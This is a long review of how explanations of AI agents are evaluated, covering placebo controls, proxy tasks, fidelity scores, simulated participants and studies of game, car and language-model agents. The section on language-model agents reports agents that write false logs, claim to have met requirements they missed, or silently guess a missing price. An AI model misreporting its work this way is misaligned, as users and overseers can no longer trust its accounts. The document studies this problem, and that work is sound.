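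Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people from Prolific to choose the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the American state pension. The best age depends on income, lifespan and marriage, and few participants knew the rules. All three groups of 63 practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also received explanations that helped them work out the answer. Of the two control groups, one received placebo explanations that added no new information, and the other received none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

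This design avoids giving away the answer, because the explanations were no longer on the screen during the test. People who had seen real explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had seen placebos (p = 0.0025) and earned larger bonuses (p = 0.0075). The placebo group did no better than the group with no explanations. Yet satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the real and placebo explanations, so a satisfaction survey would have given no reason to prefer the ones that worked. With 63 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

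The experiment also shows why a placebo should not replace the group with no explanation. The real explanations reduced errors significantly compared with the placebo, but not compared with no explanation (p = 0.073). Practice had a time limit, so reading empty explanations may have put the placebo group at a slight disadvantage. If the placebo group were the only comparison, researchers could mistake that disadvantage for a benefit of the real explanations.

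The advice in this experiment came from a pension calculator, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so it did not test XRL. An earlier experiment by the same team was closer to XRL. MTurk workers practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant, and those given useful explanations did better on later tests than those given placebo explanations.

People do not always fall for placebo explanations. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations raised trust as much as real ones did in a system that recommended healthy choices. But they also cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningful and meaningless heatmaps had significantly different effects on people's confidence. A placebo is probably more convincing when it is harder to check. People can see at once that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a photograph, but an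 unhelpful sentence about pensions may seem reasonable to someone who doesn't know the rules.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a more convincing placebo, an explanation written for a different case. Researchers studying agents could similarly show a saliency map or a set of reward bars from another moment in the game, which would look just like the real explanation.

### Understanding an agent and making a decision

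A correct answer in a test doesn't prove that an explanation is useful either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared explanations that used examples with explanations that used rules. A proxy task is a simplified stand-in for real use, such as predicting what the AI will say. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that both kinds of explanation improved people's decisions compared with no explanation, but that people may prefer one kind in a simulated task and the other in a real application. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary of the paper, neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models predicted well how people and AI performed together. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how the team performs.

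The previous study was not about reinforcement-learning agents, but Huber and colleagues found a similar gap with agents that played Pac-Man. After identifying what mattered to each agent, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The counterfactual pictures had improved participants' understanding of the agents but made no significant difference to these choices.

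The agents' results suggest why. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average, roughly nine times as long as the others, but scored only 944 points. The agent that hunted blue ghosts scored 2,036. Someone could understand both agents perfectly and still choose the cautious one to score points, because a longer game would seem to bring a higher score. To choose well, people also had to know how scoring works in Pac-Man, which the explanations of the agents did not cover.

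Predicting an agent's goal is also a proxy task, so the results of Towers and colleagues don't show that the videos would help developers find faults.

### Why researchers should still ask for opinions

People can't benefit from an explanation they refuse to use. In the COViz study, most people ranked the best explanation last, and in everyday use many of them might ignore half of it or turn it off. Amitai and colleagues suggest presenting the information in stages and letting people control how much they see. Researchers could not have seen the need for this from right answers alone. They can also learn from participants' comments about problems that are easy to fix, like the glitches in the counterfactual pictures.

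People's stated opinions do not always predict their behaviour. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes people who said that they trusted a model but did not follow its suggestions, and recommends measuring both what people say and what they do. Researchers who want to know whether people would use an explanation could make it optional and count how often participants open it.

Confidence is more informative when researchers compare it with accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people with strong but false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than people who saw no explanation. An operator who knows that they don't understand an agent can ask for help or take over, but one who is confidently wrong probably won't. So an explanation that makes people more confident but no more accurate could do harm.

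Some goals are also subjective. To find out whether an agent is less tiring or frustrating to work with, researchers have to ask the people who work with it. Perceived fairness is also subjective, but a higher rating isn't always better, because a good explanation of an unfair system should lower people's opinion of it.

### Which claims each measure can support

A paper can make several claims about one explanation, and each needs its own evidence. Satisfaction ratings are enough to support only the first claim in the table.

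| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| People like the explanation | Satisfaction ratings, compared with those for a placebo if the claim is about its content |
| People think they understand the agent | Self-rated understanding |
| People know when they don't understand | Confidence in each answer, compared with whether it was right |
| People can anticipate the agent | Predictions of its next action in new situations, compared with those of people who only watched it |
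| People know what the agent is trying to do | Goal prediction, with results for each goal and a check for favourite answers |
| People know what would change the agent's behaviour | Counterfactual predictions that the explanation has not already answered |
| The content of the explanation made the difference | Better results than with a placebo, and also than with no explanation |
| The explanation helps people do their job | Performance of the intended users, with and without it, on the real task or one very close to it |

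## Do results from game-playing agents apply to robots and language-model agents?

People probably react to explanations in similar ways well beyond games, but the kind of explanation that works best may differ. In studies of simulated cars and language-model agents, as in studies of games, people judged an agent partly by its explanations, and their confidence was a poor sign of whether they were right. But there are few such studies, and hardly any compare giving an explanation with giving none.

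Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, 16 used video games, five used grid worlds, four used robots and two used self-driving cars, with some papers in more than one group. Only six papers tried their method on more than one example, and each of those stayed within one domain, such as by using several games. The reviewers judged every example to be a toy problem or deliberately small. Pac-Man has remained popular in user studies since the review came out in 2021.

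### Why researchers use games

Researchers know a game's rules exactly and choose the agent's reward function, so they can check people's answers about the agent's goal or what it would have done in another situation. A game agent costs little to train and harms nobody when it fails. Lay participants can learn the rules in a few minutes.

Small examples also keep the explanation methods workable. According to Wells and Bednarz, most researchers kept their examples small because the number of possible situations grows quickly. An agent that observes ten yes-or-no facts can face 1,024 situations, and one that observes 30 can face more than a billion.

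Games leave out much of what matters in real use. A participant who misunderstands a Pac-Man agent loses a small bonus at most, but misunderstanding a self-driving car could get someone hurt. Higher stakes could make people read an explanation more carefully, or leave them no time to read it. Participants also usually see a game agent only once, for an hour or two at most, while an operator may work with the same agent for months and learn how it behaves without any explanation. And the students and crowd workers in most game studies aren't responsible for the result the way a professional would be.

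### Explanations from cars and robots

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) and the dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describe the same simulated driving experiment, which tested what happens when a self-driving car gives wrong explanations. The 232 participants received explanations by video and audio. They rated how comfortable they were relying on the car, whether they preferred to rely on it or take control, how satisfied they were with the explanation and how confident they were in the car's driving. Errors in the explanations lowered all four ratings, even though the driving stayed the same.

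The researchers were surprised that people thought less of the driving, but this reaction may be reasonable. If a car announces that it is slowing down for a cyclist and there is no cyclist, a passenger has some reason to wonder what else it gets wrong. Similarly, in the three-robot experiment by Ehsan and colleagues, people had more confidence in some robots than in others, although all three made identical moves. However, none of the four ratings has a right answer, so the driving experiment doesn't show whether accurate explanations help people anticipate what a car will do.

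In *What's Happening* (2025), which presents software that describes a self-driving car's actions, 27 of 30 participants predicted that they would trust a car much more if it could explain what it did. Madumal and colleagues instead measured trust in their StarCraft II agent and found that explanations made no significant difference.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, which checked participants' answers against correct ones, well-chosen examples helped people recognise how a simulated car would drive. Videos were also successful in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study by Towers and colleagues. But a simulated car in a few short situations is much like a game, so the agreement between the two studies is little evidence about real roads.

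One version of Pynadath and colleagues' simulated scouting robot was always right. Wells and Bednarz report that people stopped questioning its decisions and may have ignored some of its explanations. A study with a near-perfect agent can therefore find no effect from explanations simply because people accept everything the agent recommends.

### What counts as an explanation from a language-model agent?

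A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a written request in a series of steps. If someone asks one how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the agent can produce at least four kinds of text that people might treat as an explanation.

- A plan, shown beforehand: "Open the aquarium's website, find both prices and compare them."
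- A log of actions: "Clicked on *Tickets*."
- Written reasoning, produced along the way: "There is no price for a five-year-old, so I will estimate one."
- A summary, written afterwards: "Annual passes would save you $120."

Plans, summaries and logs can each leave out something important. The agent may depart from its plan, and the summary may not mention that a price was a guess. A log that ordinary software records automatically is good evidence of what the agent did, but not of why. If the language model writes the log itself, the log can also be wrong about what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who ordered food through an agent and believed a log entry that three items were in the basket, when there were only two.

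People who use these agents for work are often aware of the problem. Of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 67.0% checked an agent's reasoning, logs or record of steps, and 62.6% had doubts about the actions agents claimed to be taking. Less experienced users may not know which text is meant to be an explanation. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant mistook a technical description of a web page's contents for the agent's reasoning, and then misdescribed what the agent had done.

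### Why fluent text can mislead

Like the *Frogger* rationales, a language model's reasons for an action may have little to do with what caused it, because the model produces them as it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. But a modern language model can also write at length, refer to details of the task and answer follow-up questions, which makes its reasons more convincing.

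Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with single answers, not with agents. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, 25 for each of five groups. Everyone judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

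A different language model wrote the arguments after the first model had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how the first model reached its answers. Yet people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI got its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning. This difference is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for several ratings from each person.

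Palod and colleagues also claim that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support only half of this claim.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
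| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four percentage points. Each condition had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce that difference or the seven-point improvement from seeing both sides. The study is good evidence that people can't tell a real account of an answer from an invented one, but weak evidence that either kind leads them to accept wrong answers.

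### Trusting a plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran the largest of these studies of language-model agents, *Plan-Then-Execute*. They calculated that they needed 244 participants, recruited 347 through Prolific and kept 248. Participants spent about 30 minutes using an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Most had some experience with language models, but the tasks weren't their own errands and involved no real money or bookings.

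Every participant saw the agent's plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. The table shows how often those 63 trusted the plan and how often the agent then succeeded.

| Task | Experts' view of the plan | People who trusted it | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
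| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate varied from almost nothing to almost perfect. He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans can mislead people. They scored trust as justified only if experts had given the plan full marks, but these marks were a poor guide to whether the agent succeeded. Even someone who judged plans perfectly would have been wrong about two tasks. The agent usually paid the credit card bill despite a flawed plan, and it nearly always failed at the Japan trip despite a correct one, because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

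Watching the agent work helped people notice a failure more than reading its plan did. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Of the 63 people, 11% distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the result. About half still believed the task had succeeded, although it had failed for everyone.

Involving people in the agent's work had mixed effects. Those who could approve or change each action on the Japan trip, but not edit the plan, got the right result 23% of the time. People who could edit correct plans often made them worse. The experiment tested the effects of involvement rather than explanations. Everyone saw a plan, so it can't show whether people would have trusted the agent less without one.

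### Checking what an agent did

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants were plausible users because they knew something about agents. But the researchers don't name the firm, so readers can't tell whether the participants were their coworkers.

In the first study, people used the agent themselves. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. In the second study, people checked finished work using three kinds of summary. Those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's approach made sense to them. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

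The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Each person judged eight results, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. They used the new display for four and the ordinary record of steps for the other four. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display.

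When people accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. There were only 11 such answers for each display, so the true difference could be close to zero. A likely cause of the higher confidence is the way the researchers prepared the lists by hand. They ticked off a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false, so people saw a row of green ticks next to a wrong answer.

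Two studies of coding agents, which write and test software, had better results. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people who had used coding agents. Each person saw parts of ten records from real programming sessions, five as a diagram of the agent's steps and five as the agent's usual text log, and answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as where or why an error had occurred. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log (p < 0.01). They also took 44 seconds per question with the diagram, compared with 100 with the log. The comparison is realistic because users of this agent would otherwise read the log. However, the diagram marks errors in red, which may have made some questions much easier.

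*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested reports that explain why a coding agent failed. Ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs, such as design, each looked at three failures. They saw one as a raw record, one with an explanation from a general chatbot, and one with the new report.

| Identified the cause correctly | Raw record | With chatbot explanation | New report |
|---|---|---|---|
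| Developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical staff | 18% | 52% | 76% |

These are large improvements, but participants had to name the cause of the failure and propose a fix, and the report already contained both, so they may have copied the answers. The system that wrote the reports also assigned six of 32 failures to the wrong category, so a more useful test would show people some wrong reports and count how many they caught. Joshi doesn't state where the participants came from, and each person saw only one failure of each kind.

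Other recent studies are about using agents in general. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people new to agents each had a one-hour session in which they tried two tasks with a commercial agent, Operator or Manus, and talked through what they were doing. Such studies can show where people get stuck, but not whether an explanation would help them.

Very little of this research tests explanations themselves. The study by He and colleagues varied how much control people had, while those by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues compared ways of displaying the same record. Joshi comes closest by comparing explanations with a raw record. None of the four studies had a placebo explanation or a group that saw only the agent's final result.

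### Minutes of study, hours of work

Participants in these studies see very short pieces of work. The StarCraft II clips lasted 15 seconds, and people had about five minutes to check each web task. Agents can now take on far longer jobs. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". This means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long, which is about two working days. The agent may finish much sooner, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

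Checking work on this scale differs from answering questions about an excerpt. Suppose the record of a long job has 200 parts like those in the study by Yan and colleagues, and one part contains a serious mistake. Reading them all at 44 seconds each would take nearly two and a half hours. If the reader also wrongly suspected 5% of the sound parts, there would be about ten false alarms for the one real mistake. Yan and colleagues' participants didn't have to search a full record, because the researchers chose which part to show them.

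Short tasks may also make explanations look less important than they are. Many participants in the third web study checked the answer by doing the task again themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest may have reduced the difference between the displays. A person can't redo two days of an agent's work in five minutes, so they would have to rely much more on the agent's own account. A good explanation could then help more, and a misleading one could do more harm.

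The share of wrong results also matters. Half of the answers were wrong in the exam study and the third web study, so people had good reason to stay alert. Someone whose agent has been right 50 times in a row may barely look at the next result, just as people stopped questioning the perfect scouting robot.

### Which findings are likely to carry over?

Studies of game agents, a pension calculator, exam answers and everyday plans have all found a gap between how well people feel they understand and what they actually know. These tasks have little in common, so the gap probably comes from the way people judge explanations, and researchers should expect it with new kinds of agent. People also seem to judge an agent's ability by its explanations, whether the agent is a cartoon robot or a car. Explanations of other agents are also likely to demand users' attention. Decision trees slowed down expert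 Minecraft players, and several people in the third web study found the amount of information overwhelming even with a guide.

Rankings of explanations from game studies are much less likely to apply. Reward bars need a separate forecast for each type of reward, which a language-model agent normally doesn't give its users. The success of videos in *Ms. Pac-Man* also doesn't show that videos would work for these agents, because people can't see why an agent chose one website over another in the way they can see a character avoid a ghost.

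The tests also need to change. An agent that can type any command has no list of four possible moves for people to choose from. Asking people to name its goal is of limited use when the user has just given it one. It is more important to ask them whether the agent did what the user asked and nothing else. To have a correct answer to check against, researchers can use records with a known fault, such as an invented price or a purchase that nobody requested, and count how many people find it. A summary of a different attempt at the same task could serve as the placebo.

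Neither the studies of games nor the newer studies show what happens over months of use. Yan and colleagues invited eight experts to keep using their system in their daily work, but they present the results only as examples and did not measure whether the experts got better at spotting mistakes. With practice, users might learn which parts of an explanation deserve attention, or they might stop reading explanations. To find out, researchers would have to follow professionals who use an agent for their own work and test them again after several weeks.

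## Can computed scores or simulated participants replace people?

Computed scores can show whether an explanation matches what an agent does, which people usually can't judge for themselves, but not whether anyone understands the explanation. Language models that stand in for participants have reproduced some findings from studies with people, but they have also gained a lot from kinds of explanation that barely helped people. Neither computed scores nor language models can yet replace participants when researchers want to claim that people understand an agent.

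### What a fidelity score leaves out

Researchers often explain an agent by training a simpler policy to copy it. The copy may be a decision tree, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the copy and the agent choose the same action. With π for the agent's policy, π̂ for the copy and N test states,

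$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A tree that agrees with the agent in 90 of 100 states has a fidelity of 90%.

Fidelity gives every state the same weight. Suppose ten of the 100 states are forks beside ice in the grid world, where going *up* instead of *right* lowers the expected return by 1.61 points. The others are open floor, where a wrong step hardly lowers it. A tree that is wrong only at the ten forks has the same fidelity as one that is wrong only at ten open-floor states, but it is wrong about every decision that people need explained.

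A useless tree can also score well. If the agent goes right in 90 of the 100 states, the single rule "always go right" matches it 90% of the time. In *ReShap*, the recordings of one type of agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner* contained only one action, so a one-line rule would have matched them perfectly. Researchers should therefore report the score a copy would get by always choosing the agent's most common action.

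Even if a copy matches all of an agent's actions, it may not choose them for the same reasons. Greydanus and colleagues trained a *Breakout* agent that relied on hints at the top of the screen. A decision tree that used only the ball and the paddle might predict most of that agent's moves and still give a false account of how the agent chose them.

Fidelity also doesn't depend on who reads the explanation. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and the tree's fidelity is 90%. Someone who follows the tree without mistakes will predict the agent correctly 90% of the time. Someone who misreads the tree 30% of the time will be right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases, since a misreading helps only where the tree is wrong. Someone who can't follow the tree and guesses will be right half the time.

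In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy an agent that manages the connections in a power grid. The tree matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9% when a match among the top three choices was enough. An operator who wants to know what the agent will do next needs the lower figure. The tree is also 18 levels deep, so a reader may have to answer 18 questions to find one action. A simpler explanation can still be more faithful than a complex one. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, had 190,628 nodes and was far harder to read, but it matched the agent in only 63.3% of states.

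### A substitute that plays well

Researchers also run the copy in the agent's place and compare its reward with the agent's. The results below come from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which used standard simulated control tasks.

| Task | Average reward of the tree | Average reward of the agent it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
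| Lunar Lander | 233 | 149 |

The Half Cheetah tree lost 44% of the agent's reward, so it missed something important. The Lunar Lander tree earned more than the agent, which makes it a promising replacement but a questionable explanation. Unless the gap is due to luck, the tree must act differently from the agent in states that matter. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) sensibly measures how often the copy completes the task and how much reward it earns separately from how closely its motor commands follow the agent's.

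The SILVER study tested people on a *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, chosen partly because it outperformed the agent. Participants had to work out the tree's action, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree. This shows whether people can read the tree, but not whether they can predict the agent. The questions in *ReShap* use values such as 6909.615 for "Feature 2", so a person could follow the right branches without knowing what Feature 2 is in the game.

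Some researchers also try to compute readability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring how long a policy takes to choose an action and how much memory it uses, which avoids the cost of a user study. These measurements are easy to repeat, but they capture how much computation a policy needs rather than how easily people can read the policy. Even the number of leaves in a tree is a doubtful measure of readability because, as the pruning paper acknowledges, people may find a larger tree more readable if it uses attributes they understand.

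### Stability

*XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tools for comparing explanations of agents, includes scores for explanations that rank the features of a state by importance. To test fidelity, the software masks features and measures how the agent's output changes. If an explanation is faithful, masking the features it ranks as most important should change the output a lot.

One stability test makes small changes to the state and finds the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. If a 1% change in the agent's position changes the importance scores by 20%, the ratio is 20. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation. However, a saliency map that always highlights the centre of the screen would be useless even though it is perfectly stable. A good explanation may also need to change abruptly, for example when one more step makes the agent switch from the short route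 to the long one.

### Do higher scores mean that people understand more?

The evidence on this question comes almost entirely from AI systems that classify images or other data, not from agents. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, of which 47 compared the maps with no explanation. Benefits appeared in 26 of these studies, null effects in 33 and harm in 14. A study could count in all three groups if its results varied between conditions, so the figures don't show how large or consistent the effects were.

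Fourteen of the 68 studies compared people's results with automated metrics. The review concludes that the two typically diverge, but it cites six publications for this and gives no tally. It also found that the quality of a saliency map often made little difference. For example, people estimating ages from photographs of faces did as well with distorted maps as with normal ones.

The review's explanation is that a map helps only if the task depends on knowing where to look. Wrinkles are easy to find, but a map doesn't show how to estimate age from them. In a simulated quality-control task where location did matter, misplaced highlights made people perform worse than they did with no highlights. A fidelity score might therefore predict people's performance in one task but not in another. The review's closest example to a study of an agent is a chess study in which one kind of saliency map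 helped experienced players choose moves. Two other kinds made them play worse because they highlighted too few or too many positions.

Another weakness of studies that compare existing methods is that the methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, so any of these differences could explain why people do better with one of them.

### An experiment that controlled correctness

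In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the AI. Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether "the AI" would put it in class A or class B. Each line contained a small added peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of the line, and depending on the condition, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the added peak or valley. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

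The 200 participants, recruited through Prolific, had at least a bachelor's degree. They practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average predictions correct | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
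| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 14.8 percentage points worse at 85% to 1.7 points better. Scores in the 100% group varied more than the researchers had expected, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between these two groups, rather than the planned 8.6.

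Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference, but a steady decline would look much the same. People's average accuracy fell by about 7 points from 100% to 85% and by 8 points from 85% to 70%. At 70% it was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall further. The researchers also ruled out a further drop of 10 points between 70% and 55%, but a drop that large would have put people below guessing.

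Many people predicted poorly even with a perfectly correct explanation. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, though a pattern in a wavy line is also hard to put into words.

Self-reports were a poor substitute for the test. In the 55% group, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even those correlations were at most moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

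The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the 70% heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. Its percentages also don't apply directly to agents, because an 85% heatmap is mostly in the right place every time, while a tree with 85% fidelity gets most actions right and the rest completely wrong.

### Language models as participants

Some researchers use language models in place of participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023) with language models. In the original, people saw causal or counterfactual explanations of an app's predictions about a familiar subject (whether a driver was over the alcohol limit) or an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe).

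The researchers gave seven language models the same cases as text. They prompted the models to rate how helpful each explanation was, predict the app's output in new cases and state their confidence, choosing each answer from a fixed list. In one version, the models also received their earlier answers, to imitate a person who learns during the study. The researchers also varied the order of the cases and averaged the results of repeated runs.

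The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical outcomes. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched people on every outcome for predictions. The models did worst on confidence. Their scores still differed from people's, even where the same comparisons were significant.

Six matches out of nine is not impressive, because a model would get at least six about a quarter of the time if each match were a coin toss, and the researchers had seven models to choose from. A match required both the averages and the significance tests to agree, so the odds of a chance match were probably somewhat lower than one in two. But the original experiment may also have been in the models' training data, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge.

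*ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test explanations on a large scale, cites this result as evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to correlate with those from people. It adds that simulated users don't replace studies with real users.

A more recent comparison by Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, is less encouraging. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer, and gave two language models a similar task.

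| Who predicted the answers | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 30 to 32 percentage points |
| Stronger language model | 15 to 16 percentage points |
| People | 2 percentage points (61.4% to 63.4%) |

People gained only 14 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but a researcher who had tested only the language models would have expected a much larger benefit for people.

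The comparison isn't exact, because the language models' averages cover explanations from three models and more questions than people saw. The language models could also decline to guess, which apparently counted against their accuracy, so explanations may have helped partly by making them decline less often. But on the questions that people answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

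None of these comparisons between language models and people used explanations of agents. The closest test is in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), where a language-model agent chose a particular message 91% of the time with an explanation and 47% without one. This shows that the explanation influenced the agent's choice, but not that a person would have understood it or made the same choice. The paper also reports separate user studies.

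Researchers can also simulate any number of participants. A thousand runs of one model measure that model very precisely but don't show how people differ from it. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more promising approach, training a simulator on real people's decisions to predict what share of people will choose each option after reading an explanation. Researchers still need people to train such a simulator, and new participants to check explanations designed with its help, since those explanations could score well only because of the simulator's mistakes.

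### What each side gets right

There are good arguments for computed scores besides cost. Two laboratories can calculate fidelity on the same states and get the same answer, and Milani and colleagues call for benchmarks with shared environments and metrics. More importantly, people may like a false explanation, as many did in the study by Palod and colleagues when a different model had written the argument. Finding that mistake required comparing the explanation with its source, which adding participants would not have done.

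Others, including Pičulin and colleagues, argue instead that a score computed without people can't establish that anyone understood the explanation. Baer's results support this, because many participants in the 100% group performed near chance even though their heatmaps were as correct as possible. Doshi-Velez and Kim prefer to test a kind of explanation on people first and compute scores afterwards, which allows for both arguments.

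The dispute is partly about different claims, and a good result of one kind can't fill a gap in another.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | The copy chooses the agent's actions in the tested states | Whether it has the agent's reasons, and whether people can follow it |
| High reward for the copy | The copy could do the job itself | Whether it behaves like the agent |
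| High stability | Small changes in the state don't greatly change the explanation | Whether the explanation is correct |
| Correct answers from a language model | The model could work out the answers from what it saw | Whether people would do the same |
| More correct answers from people than in a control group | The explanation helped people like the participants with this task | Whether it is true of the agent in other situations |

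### Using scores before and after a user study

It makes sense to calculate fidelity first, with separate figures for the states where a wrong action has the worst consequences. If an explanation fails in those states, researchers can fix it before they pay anyone to read it.

Researchers can use a language model to rehearse a study before running it with people. If the model can answer the test questions from the explanation without any description of the new situation, the explanation probably gives the answers away. If the model misreads the instructions, some people may too. Even if the model succeeds, researchers still need to run the test with people.

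The study with people could borrow Baer's design. Researchers might show different groups trees that match an agent in 95%, 85% or 75% of important states, and show another group only the agent's behaviour. If people predict the agent more accurately when the tree's fidelity is higher, the score is useful for that kind of tree and task. Researchers can also test whether people notice errors in explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which participants predict an agent's next move before and after seeing an explanation, and mark explanations that seem hallucinated. Comparing those marks with a computed check of each explanation would show how many false explanations people accept.

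After such a study, developers could use fidelity to check small changes to the same method without recruiting people each time. They would need new participants if they changed the type of explanation, the task or the intended users.
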